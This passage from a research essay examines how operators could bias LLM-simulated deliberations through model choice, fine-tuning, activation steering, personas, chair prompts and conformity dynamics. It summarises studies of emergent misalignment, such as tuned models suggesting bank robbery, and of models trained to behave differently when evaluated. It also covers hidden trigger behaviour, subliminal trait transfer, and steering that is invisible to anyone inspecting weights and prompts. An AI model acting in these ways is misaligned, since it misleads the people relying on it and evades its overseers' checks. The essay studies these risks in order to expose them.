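where each group contains the runs that share one option, such as one base model. The base model had the largest η², at 0.090. Letting agents see their own survey answers came next, at 0.028. So knowing which model produced a run accounts for about 9% of the differences between runs in how much consensus changed. Everything else, including chance and combinations of settings, accounts for the other 91%. The published averages reproduce the figure if the untuned Qwen counts as a fifth model, so a small part of the 9% reflects tuning.

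This is weak evidence either way about whether the model decides the conclusion. The measure doesn't capture which opinion won. If one model's agents always ended 80% in favour of a proposal and another's always ended 80% against it, from the same starting level of consensus, the change in consensus would be identical and η² would be zero. The percentage also describes single runs in which every other setting varied. An operator can fix those settings and run the simulation many times, which averages out chance and leaves the difference between the models' averages. Consensus fell by 9.5 percentage points on average with Llama-3.1-Minitaur-8B and rose by 2.5 points with Gemma.

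The effect may also look larger than it is because the models started from different levels of consensus, which could explain part of the later differences. The number of agents had a larger η² than the model (0.23 against 0.20) for the rate at which agents changed their opinions, though the researchers think this is probably an artefact of how often they surveyed the agents. The study had no human comparison, so it doesn't show which model behaved most like people.

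Two results show how the choice of model compares with more obvious forms of influence. The news account, which held the best-connected position in the network and posted one-sided stories, had no measurable effect on the change in consensus. But when agents used the untuned Qwen with short demographic personas, they began in complete agreement on two of the three survey questions and 91% agreement on the third, so the choice of model had settled the majority view before any discussion began.

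The effect of other settings also depended on the model. Letting agents see their own survey answers reduced the fall in consensus from 10.7 points to 0.4 with the tuned Qwen but made no difference with Minitaur. Similarly, Wali and Tayyab found that showing simulated voters the statements of other participants reduced GPT-5.1's movement towards hostility from +0.50 to +0.17 but made Gemini exaggerate the human change even more. Testing a model under one set of rules therefore does not reliably predict how it will behave under another.

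### Choosing a model as choosing a theory

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, argue that choosing a model for a social simulation also means choosing the theory of human behaviour behind it. They placed 225 agents in nine neighbourhoods with 50 places each. An agent's satisfaction was 2ρ when the share of places taken in its neighbourhood, ρ, was at most half, and 1.5 − ρ above that. Satisfaction is highest at half full, so everyone does best with 25 agents in each neighbourhood.

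The formula gives agents an incentive to move in ways that hurt the group. Suppose one neighbourhood has 20 residents, each with a satisfaction of 0.8, and another has 30, each with 0.9. If an agent moves from the first to the second, its satisfaction rises to 0.88. But satisfaction falls to 0.76 for the 19 neighbours left behind and to 0.88 for the 30 new neighbours, so total satisfaction drops by 1.28. The instructions told agents to consider both their own satisfaction and the total, and let them decide how to weigh the two.

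With OpenAI's o3-mini, 54.5% of moves reduced the total and left the mover no worse off, and no move raised the total unless the mover also gained. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.8% of moves raised the total but left the mover no better off, and no move reduced it. The Gemini agents reached the best possible arrangement, while the o3-mini agents settled at 86% of the maximum.

Li and colleagues suggest that the more selfish models are better for simulating real societies, but they did not compare the models with people. Their agents were also identical and had no personas, and adding detailed ones might narrow the gap. The argument still matters for a long reflection, where participants would have to decide, among other things, how much people should give up for others. Choosing a model that always favours the group, or always the individual, could settle that question before the discussion starts.

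Models also differ in their moral verdicts. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models from different companies. All five agreed on 79. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed. That average would result if one model dissented on about 15 scenarios and the models split three to two on the other six. Someone free to pick any of the five could obtain either verdict on about a fifth of the questions. Moral philosophers also dispute most of these 21 cases. Switching on the models' reasoning mode raised the average to 6.7 pairs. Madur wrote the scenarios alone. The models had no personas, so the results don't show how far personas would change the verdicts.

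Everyday dilemmas produce more disagreement. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) covers 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Any two of the four models tested gave the same verdict in 63% to 77% of cases.

Mixing several models in one deliberation would not make the choice of models neutral, because some change their verdicts more readily than others. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which used 1,000 posts from the same forum, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its verdict in 28.2% of its debates with GPT-4.1, which changed its own in 3.1%. A model that rarely changes its verdict would have more influence over a mixed group. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a simulation of the jury in the film *12 Angry Men*, links this rigidity to how heavily developers trained a model to be helpful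 and safe, not to its size.

### Testing in private and keeping the favourite

An operator who can run several models before publishing can pick one whose simulated deliberators reach the conclusion the operator wants. If each of six models independently has a 30% chance of reaching that conclusion, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. The operator can then publish a genuine result from an unaltered model and leave out the other five.

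Trying more base models does much less to help an operator steer the conclusion if the models all lean the same way, as they did after the nuclear debate. The operator could get around this by stopping the deliberation earlier, or by trying many prompts as well as many models. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports that such choices can produce dramatically different estimates even for simple effects.

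The operator also needs a public reason for the choice, and it is easy to find one. The nuclear study contains several reasonable tests of which model is most faithful to the real panel, and they favour different models:

| Test of fidelity | Best model | Its final support for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the panel before any information | Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 36.9% |
| Closest after reading both sides | Qwen-3.8-flash | 43.0% |
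| Closest after deliberation | GPT-4.1-mini | 49.1% |
| Ranks all demographic and political groups correctly | GPT-6-sol and GPT-6-luna | 44.2% and 45.0% |

An operator can look at the conclusions before choosing the test. A reflection on values would have no real panel to check its conclusion against, so only the first and last kinds of test would be available, and both measure present opinions.

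A team can select a model for its conclusion without intending to. After trying three models, it may decide that one is malfunctioning because its simulated people reach a conclusion the team finds absurd. Dropping that model has the same effect as choosing for the conclusion. The simplest protection is for the operator to publish its choice of model and its test of fidelity before the first run, and to promise to report every run. This only works if someone can check that there were no earlier private runs, which is difficult when anyone can buy access to the same models.

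The choice of base model would probably matter more in a long deliberation if simulated people keep drifting towards the model's default, as in the toy model of drift, because the choice would then determine where everyone ends up. The nuclear debates lasted only three rounds. The differences between the models narrowed over those rounds, but they might keep narrowing or widen again over thousands.

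### Why the choice is hard to revisit

Critics who suspect that a model was chosen selectively would want to rerun the simulation, but closed models make this difficult. Wali and Tayyab note that companies may filter or process a model's answers in ways outsiders can't see, so their results describe the services as sold in December 2025 and January 2026, not necessarily the underlying models. The available settings also change. Madur used the reasoning setting Anthropic documented in April 2026, but the company was recommending a different one by the time the paper appeared.

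If a critic's run gives a different conclusion, the cause could be an update, hidden processing, a changed setting or chance, and the operator can blame any of these. A developer can also withdraw a model, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the original run. The transcripts would show what the simulated people said, but not how they would have responded to a different briefing or an objection that nobody raised.

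A reflection that ran for years would probably outlast the model it began with, so someone would have to choose a successor. Park and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and found that a new model changes the simulated public even when the persona records stay the same. Each replacement would give the operator another chance to test candidate models in private, this time knowing what the deliberators had concluded so far.

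Models with downloadable weights avoid part of this problem, because anyone can store a copy and run it later. A critic could then repeat the published deliberation with the same model and settings. But this would not reveal which other models the operator had tried and rejected.

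## What can fine-tuning change without mentioning the conclusion?

An operator who chose the base model openly and for good reasons can still change it by fine-tuning before the deliberation starts. Taubenfeld and colleagues shifted simulated partisans by fine-tuning their model on political answers, and anyone who read those examples could have guessed the effect. Other researchers have found that training data on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

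Such a change reaches every participant, so a larger panel doesn't dilute it. Suppose each simulated person's view is wrong by a random amount with standard deviation σ, plus a shift b that tuning gives to everyone. The expected squared error of the average over N people is then

σ²/N + b²

If σ = 2 on a ten-point scale and 1,000 people take part, the first term is 0.004. A shared shift of half a point adds 0.25 regardless of the number of people.

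### Bad code, bad advice and old bird names

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health and law to car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any of the fields made it give harmful answers to unrelated test questions, while tuning on correct answers did not. A version tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed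 money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so a reviewer who removed only the obvious errors would have left in the more harmful data.

Emergent misalignment has limits. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven across test questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT, on three kinds of bad advice, but made ordinary chat half of the training data. Only one of the six tuned models showed significant misalignment, in 18% of its answers. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. A few bad examples in a large, otherwise sound training set would therefore probably do little harm of this kind.

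Harmless training data can have broad effects. In a follow-up, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. It stated, for example, that the United States has 38 states, which was last true in 1889. Such a model might also express the moral views of that period, which would matter far more to a reflection on values than a wrong count of states.

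In these experiments, the model answered questions in its usual role as an assistant. Whether the changes would carry over to the people it simulates depends on why narrow training has broad effects.

### Which character would give this answer?

The best-known explanation comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic. In this account, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires predicting what its authors and characters would say. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is less likely to be a competent, ethical helper and more likely to be malicious or sarcastic, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious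 in general.

In its strictest form, this account treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. For a request x, an answer y and a possible character c,

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c)

so training favours whichever characters were likely to give that answer. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change x and leave y alone. When researchers trained on the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it, the model did not become broadly misaligned. A helpful character would also write insecure code on request, so the code no longer counts as evidence of malice.

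Wang and colleagues found support inside GPT-4o, using a tool that splits the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into about 2.1 million features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same in four open-weight models and induced misalignment in up to 62% of answers. They traced the responsible features to web pages about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds evidence that the relevant representation exists before the narrow tuning.

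However, the account explains known results more easily than it predicts new ones. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so persona selection could also have predicted a careless assistant. Suppose careless characters start out 20 times as common as malicious ones, but a malicious character is 5% more likely to write each training example. After 100 independent examples, the odds favor the malicious character by 1.05¹⁰⁰/20, or about 6.6 to 1. If the careless character were 5% more likely to write each example instead, the odds would favor it by about 2,600 to 1. The prediction depends on a small difference that nobody measured beforehand, so it would be hard to foresee what a new set of tuning data will do to a panel of simulated people.

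Under persona selection, fine-tuning may also change characters other than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that promised a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the outcome the Assistant would prefer was systematically more likely, while the pretrained version of the model stayed near even odds. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected what the model wrote as the user. One possible explanation is that the Assistant's traits leak into every character the model writes. If so, tuning the Assistant would also change simulated deliberators meant to be other people.

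Other explanations don't depend on characters. Some researchers argue that training reaches broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject, although persona selection could be why. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the distance between a test question and the centre of the training data, measured before tuning, predicts harmful answers afterwards. A model told to play an evil character shows a different pattern, which is evidence against the idea that tuning switches the model to a generally evil persona.

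### A test with a hundred invented people

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful tuning damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. Such damage would be worse for simulated deliberators than a change in the Assistant alone. Their experiment is the closest test so far of what narrow tuning does to simulated people.

The study used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, each in three versions: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. Each version answered a 30-item moral questionnaire ten times as each of 100 invented people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. The table shows GPT-4o's results on this questionnaire and on a personality questionnaire that the same invented people answered.

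| Version of GPT-4o | Moral answers at either end of the scale | Personality answers at either end of the scale | Moral answers that varied by four or more points when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 29.8% | 0 of 3,000 |
| Tuned on secure code | 48% | 27.1% | 2 of 3,000 |
| Tuned on insecure code | 73% | 60.4% | 109 of 3,000 |

On the moral scale of 0 to 5, a change of four points amounts to a different opinion. All four model families gave more extreme moral answers after tuning on insecure code. Their answers also became less repeatable, with the measure of stability falling by 75% on average after tuning on insecure code, and by 60% after tuning on secure code.

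Fine-tuning that makes answers more extreme could change a group's decision without favouring either side. Suppose four people in a group of five slightly agree with a proposal, at 3 on the 0-to-5 scale, and one slightly disagrees, at 2. The average is 2.8. If tuning pushes each answer to the nearest end of the scale, the ratings become four 5s and one 0, and the average rises to 4. Mild support now looks like strong support, which would matter under any decision rule that weighs strength of opinion.

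Costa and Vicente found two signs that insecure tuning did more than switch the models to a darker character. First, the original models' scores for care and fairness fell when they played openly toxic characters, but most insecure versions kept those scores high when they answered as themselves. Second, when Qwen3-235B received 1,000 different persona prompts, its final-layer activations varied along 10.5% fewer independent directions after insecure tuning than in the original model. The second sign is weak because, averaged over all 94 layers, the insecure and secure versions differed by only about half a percentage point, and each version had only one training run.

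The simulated people in the experiment had one-line descriptions, were not based on real people, and never spoke to each other. A long persona record might keep a simulated person more consistent. The experiment shows that narrow tuning can make simulated people cruder and less consistent, but not that anyone could use it to steer a panel toward a chosen conclusion.

### Preferences that travel through numbers

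Subliminal learning is easier to direct toward a chosen trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models but less consistent in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. They tested the student as an assistant, not as a simulated person.

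Their explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, let Δ be the direction in which the teacher's weights have moved, and ε a small number for how far. Let J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJΔ. One training step of size η, which reduces the squared difference between the two, moves the student's weights by ηεJᵀJΔ. The overlap of this movement with the teacher's own is

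Δ · (ηεJᵀJΔ) = ηε‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. So whatever the training text is about, imitating the teacher's outputs moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it is. If the student starts from different weights, its J differs from the teacher's, and the overlap can be positive or negative.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) has since shown that a shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment with small models (160 million parameters) that differed in known ways, and counted the runs in which the student assigned the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

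| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The shared starting point mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which is another common training method. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Most of this evidence comes from very small models and concerns preferences for animals, trees and colours. Nobody has shown that a view on population ethics can be passed on this way.

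The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. When tested with the same prompt, the student named wolves in up to 50.4% of answers. With no system prompt, it did so in at most 13.1%, against 8.9% for the untuned model. They conclude that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, but in a different and much smaller model, so differences in models and settings may explain the disagreement.

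The dependence on context is only partly reassuring for simulated people. A long persona record looks nothing like the prompts in a number exercise, but when Nief and colleagues trained without a system prompt, some preferences still transferred through the formatting markers that appear in every chat, which a simulation might also use.

The main risk comes from training data written by another model. Someone who fine-tunes simulated deliberators on invented interviews or sample debates could remove every mention of the question under discussion and still pass on some of that model's preferences. Training on what real people said avoids this problem, although whoever selects those people can still influence the result.

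### Beliefs taught through documents

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a claim by training it on documents that state the claim. In a 2023 experiment described by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though the training contained no examples of it doing so. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a version of Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code only during evaluations. It then added them when it was told that it was under evaluation, and also when it could infer this without being told.

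Tang and colleagues used this method to prepare some of their teacher models, training small models on invented documents that presented a certain animal as the one people love most. In ordinary text that didn't mention the animal, the trained model placed related words among its ten most likely next words more than a hundred times as often as the untuned model did. Tang and colleagues also found that changing where and how the documents stated the preference could greatly reduce how much of it a student model picked up, even when the teacher's own preference stayed as strong or grew stronger. Asking a tuned model about its preferences therefore won't reveal everything that training has changed.

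These experiments measured whether behaviour followed the documents, not how deeply the model held the beliefs. In a deliberation, a participant would drop a shallow belief when another produced good evidence against it. In a human group, someone may know that a claim is false and say so. But simulated participants all run on the same model, so a false claim trained into it could seem true to every one of them unless a persona record or a briefing text contradicts it. For example, a false claim about how past societies fared under some policy could influence a debate about values even if no document recommended a conclusion.

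These experiments used no documents about contested moral or political questions, and they tested assistants or small untuned models, not simulated people. It is unknown how such beliefs would hold up over a long argument.

### Changes made while the model runs

Whoever runs a model can also change its behaviour without tuning it. Researchers can find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, then add some of that direction while the model is writing. If h is the list of activations at one point in the model, v the direction for the trait and α the chosen strength, the model continues its computation with

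h′ = h + αv

Marks and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found "persona vectors" for malice, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. Of these, sycophancy would matter most in a deliberation. If simulated people already conform too readily, strengthening it could plausibly make them agree sooner on whatever view was ahead at the time.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) identified the direction in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B that is most relevant to simulated people. They had each model play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and recorded its average activations for each. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the model's default behaviour. The resulting axis measures how close the model is to its usual Assistant role, and it closely matches the main direction along which the roles differ.

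Moving the activations along this axis changed how fully a model took on a role. Lu and colleagues tested 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and researcher, which models usually adopt while still describing themselves as AI. Moving the activations slightly away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to take on the character completely. Moving them further often produced a mystical, theatrical style of speech.

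In the toy model of drift, this would amount to changing w, the weight given to the persona record relative to the model's default. A push towards the Assistant would probably lower w and draw every persona towards the model's own views, and a small push away might raise it. Nobody has tested this. Lu and colleagues asked these roles questions like "Who are you?", not questions about opinions that a debate might change.

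There are also good reasons to intervene in this way. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations and those that press a model to reflect on its own workings pull it away from the Assistant role, sometimes into harmful behaviour. Keeping its activations within a normal range along the axis reduced the harmful behaviour without reducing the model's abilities. An operator might use the same technique in good faith to keep simulated people in character through a long discussion, but would still have to choose how strongly to apply it.

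Only someone who controls the computation can use this method. That includes a closed model's developer and anyone who runs a downloadable model, but not normally an operator who buys access to a closed model. The method leaves the stored weights and the prompts unchanged, so a critic who inspected both would find no difference from an honest run.

### Why tuning attracts little suspicion

Park and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes simulated people more accurate. This gives an operator a good reason to tune, and one who refused might even look careless.

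An overall gain in accuracy is weak evidence about any single question. On a 150-item survey, the reported gain of 6.2 percentage points would be about nine more matching answers per person. A tuned model that gained 14 matching answers on everyday matters and lost five on moral ones would have the same overall gain.

Tests of general ability are no better at revealing the change. Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable drop in performance on a sample of 228 general-knowledge questions in any of their models trained on insecure code, including those whose simulated people had become much more extreme. Training can also produce a model that behaves normally until a particular cue appears in its input.

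Much of the influence that tuning has on a deliberation could be accidental. In Costa and Vicente's experiment, training GPT-4o on secure code, which few people would object to, raised the share of extreme moral answers its simulated people gave from 19% to 48%. The share of extreme personality answers hardly changed, so a team that tuned a model for some ordinary purpose and checked it only with a personality test would have missed the effect.

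Steering is deliberate when someone picks the training data, or keeps a tuned version, because of the conclusion it leads to, and accidental when the conclusion changes as a side effect of tuning for another purpose. The simulated people may say the same words in both cases, so transcripts can't show whether the steering was deliberate. That would take evidence of which data sets the operator considered, which versions it trained and what it knew about each when it chose.

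Fine-tuning also overlaps with model selection, because a team can keep the tuned version whose conclusions it finds most sensible, just as it can with base models. Tuning gives it more to choose from, because the team isn't limited to the models companies sell and can cheaply make new versions until one suits it.

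## How can personas, prompts and the rules of discussion tilt the result?

Fine-tuning requires training data and a model that the operator can train, but most other ways of influencing a deliberation only require editing text. An operator who buys access to a closed model still decides whom to simulate, what information about them to give the model, who chairs the discussion, who hears whom, when the discussion ends and how to turn the final opinions into a verdict. Every deliberation requires these decisions, so no single one looks suspicious.

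### Whose records, and who wrote them

The choice of source people can change a vote before anyone speaks. Park and colleagues' sample of Americans, for example, was 35% Democrats, above the target of 27%. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 35% of everyone else support a proposal. Support would be 47% on a panel with the target share of Democrats and 51% on the panel as recruited. Nothing suggests that anyone skewed the sample on purpose, but a skew of that size would reverse a close decision.

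Real records are also expensive, so researchers may have a model invent the personas instead. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how this affects the results. They produced about a million personas with six models whose weights anyone can download. The simplest personas contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. For the second type, a model added facts such as income and occupation from fixed categories. For the third, it also added political affiliation and leisure preferences in its own words. For the fourth, it turned the census facts into a free-form description of a person.

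The researchers then had models vote in American presidential elections as these people. When Llama 3.1 70B did both the writing and the voting, the forecast for 2024 moved further left the more of each persona the model had written. Personas with only census facts came closest to the real result. With the free descriptions, the Democratic candidate won every state. The forecasts for 2016 and 2020 shifted the same way, although those results were presumably in the model's training data. Prompts that urged neutrality made no substantial difference, and the bias also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another voted.

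The shift went beyond elections. Personas with more model-written content more often chose an expensive green car over a cheap one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they couldn't tell which personas were more accurate. The descriptions also became more positive in tone as the model wrote more of their content. The shift might well come from the model filling gaps with pleasant, idealistic people, but a measure of tone can't establish that.

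*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a stronger model. Census-only personas picked the right winner in eight of nine states. Personas with the added "objective" facts picked the right winner in five, and gave the Democrats a larger share in all nine. Even the census-only personas got the vote shares badly wrong. In California, 98.2% of them voted Democratic and none voted Republican, whereas the real result was 58.7% to 38.5%.

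Park and colleagues found that adding detail had the opposite effect, making their simulations more accurate. Their detail came from the people being simulated, a difference that someone checking only whether persona records are long and vivid would miss. Summaries of real interviews fall somewhere in between, because the facts come from the person but a model may choose which ones to keep and how to word them.

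### The chair

In many systems where several agents discuss a decision, one agent acts as chair. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, measured how much the chair's character matters. They had a simulated hospital department of seven agents discuss 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which worn discs and bone in the neck press on the spinal cord. They generated the case reports and risk assessments once, replayed them word for word in every run, and changed only the prompts of the deputy and the chair, who alone made the decision.

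One chair received no instructions about style. The consultative chair had to ask at least two junior colleagues for their opinions, the autocratic chair had to rule quickly and dismiss objections, and the avoidant chair had to magnify risks and seek more evidence. A second version of each persona described only temperament. The table gives the share of runs in which the chair chose to operate at once.

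| Chair | Rules of conduct, 20 cases | Temperament only, 20 cases | Rules, 10 cases, original model | Rules, 10 cases, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | – | 60% | 50% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 77.5% | 97% | 80% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 15% | 3% | 0% |

Over all 20 cases, the autocratic persona raised the share by 37 percentage points and the avoidant one lowered it by 55. On the ten cases used to compare models, the effects were +37 and −57. Running the chair and deputy on a different model changed each figure by only 3 to 20 points. The persona mattered more than the model here, though the comparison covers only two models and the second ran once per case. Because the prompts for both the chair and the deputy changed, the effect can't be attributed to either one alone.

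The temperament-only version is more worrying for anyone who inspects prompts, because a search of the chair's prompt for instructions about the decision would have found none. The researchers banned words such as "surgery", "test" and "delay" from the prompt, which left only a personality sketch. That sketch still produced 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant effect.

The personas mostly affected the timing of surgery. The autocratic chair planned surgery in every run, as did the chair without a persona, and the avoidant chair still planned it in 88%. Timing is also central to the long reflection, whose participants would have to decide when humanity has thought enough to take an irreversible step. An impatient chair could bring that moment forward without changing anyone's values.

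A biased chair also looks more reliable. Three runs of the same case all gave the same ruling in 50% of cases without a persona, in 85% with the autocratic chair and in 90% with the avoidant one. Most of that gain is arithmetic. If a chair gives one ruling with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, whatever the case, three runs agree with probability

p³ + (1 − p)³

which is about 81% when p = 0.93. An operator who chose the set-up with the most repeatable results would have chosen one of the two biased chairs.

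A 75-year-old man with a worsening gait also had signs of fluid build-up in the brain, which can cause the same symptom. Without a persona, the chair reached a different conclusion in each of three runs. With an autocratic persona, the chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. The patient's real doctors performed that operation, but he kept getting worse, and they later had to drain the fluid.

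The set-up of the meeting also mattered. Before each ruling, the program gave the chair a list of points to answer, including the warning signs that the simulated neurologist had graded as important for the decision. Every type of chair acted on most of these warnings, from 76% for the autocratic chair to 96% for the chair without a persona. Lesser warnings appeared only in the transcript. Across all warnings, the autocratic chair left 72% unaddressed, compared with 50% for the chair without a persona. In a debate about values, whoever writes the rule for what goes on such a list would decide which objections a hasty chair can ignore.

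### Biased participants, and who hears them

An operator could also plant a one-sided source, though the biased news account in Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues' simulated networks had no measurable effect. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) reports a clear effect from a minority of persistently biased agents. Neutral agents drifted towards them even at the weakest level of bias tested, and further as the number of biased agents grew. With Llama 3.2, the shifts were faster and larger than a standard mathematical model of opinion change predicted. The neutral agents also took up the minority's rhetoric more than its position, so they could argue like the minority when their votes had moved only moderately.

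The two results conflict less than they appear to. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues measured the news account's effect by the change in consensus, which doesn't show which opinion is winning, so the null result is weak evidence that the account changed nobody's mind. The biased agents also belonged to the group, whereas the news account was an outside publisher. Planting participants is probably the stronger method, and an operator can do it by choosing stubborn people to base the agents on.

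How far a minority's view spreads depends on who talks to whom. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Agents started out strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing that it is the same ship. In each of 100 rounds, every agent debated one random neighbour and could then move one step on a seven-point scale. The researchers varied how often agents were linked to others who shared their starting view.

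In the most lopsided version, 10 agents agreed and 90 disagreed. When links ran only between the two camps, every conversation at first included one of the 10 supporters. In this arrangement, agents using Llama 3.2 3B moved substantially towards agreement, and "agree" became the most common opinion. When agents had some links within their own camp, opinion stayed mostly on the disagreeing side.

Opinions among Gemma 3 4B agents hardly changed under any network arrangement until the researchers told each agent how opinion was divided among its neighbours. The ten supporters then gained substantial ground when agents were linked only to the opposing camp, while the majority stayed close to 90% in most of the other arrangements. The tally helped the minority much more with Llama, where "agree" became the dominant opinion in every network except the one that linked agents only to their own side.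 In both models, showing agents the division of opinion helped decide which side won.

Llama's movement was mostly towards agreeing with the statement, which suggests that wording matters. If simulated people lean towards saying yes, an operator can tilt the result by choosing whether to put "the ship is the same" or "the ship is different" to the panel. In earlier work, Cau and colleagues found that the effect of the negative wording depended heavily on the model. Their experiment covers two small models and one abstract topic, with a single network for each arrangement. It also uses a rule that moves an agent further from any view it rejects, and other rules could give other patterns. The choice of model also matters when agents attend mainly to others who share their stance. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tested this, and one model kept separate clusters of opinion.

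### How a slight leaning becomes a consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains how groups can turn a weak preference into near-unanimity, using a model that physicists developed for magnets. Suppose a group chooses between A and B, and let m be the share choosing A minus the share choosing B. Leaving out the random variation that small groups show, the lead in the next round is

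m(next) = tanh[(λzm + b) / T]

Here λ measures how strongly each agent conforms, z is the number of others whose choices it sees, b is its own leaning towards A, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. The function tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1. When λz/T is above about 1, agreement reinforces itself.

Suppose λz = 1, the agents have a small leaning of b = 0.05 toward A, and they start evenly split. With T = 2, the share choosing A settles at about 52%. With T = 0.5, it rises to 55% after one round, then 65%, 80%, 93% and 97%, and settles at 98%. Lowering T, a setting few people would think of as political, turns a near-tie into near-unanimity without changing the agents' leaning.

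Under the formula, an operator can produce the same effect in several ways. Lowering the temperature, enlarging a group in which everyone hears everyone else, and prompting agents to be more agreeable all raise λz/T. Limiting how many others each participant hears lowers it.

Okawa tested this with 11 models on choices that had no right answer, such as picking between the letters O and I, or deciding which of two sets of duties to give Jane and which to give John. The groups behaved much as the formula predicts, though the change around the threshold was gradual because they were small. In a more realistic test, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommended shares to buy. At low temperatures they settled within one or two rounds on a portfolio tilted towards American companies, and their returns suffered. At higher temperatures the initial bias had less effect.

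Mixing models also weakened the effect. Across the leanings tested, the final lead ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups that used a single model and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups. Fitted conformity was highest in DeepSeek V3 and below zero in the GPT models, which fits the finding that simulated people run by GPT-4.1 held their positions through 20 rounds of discussion.

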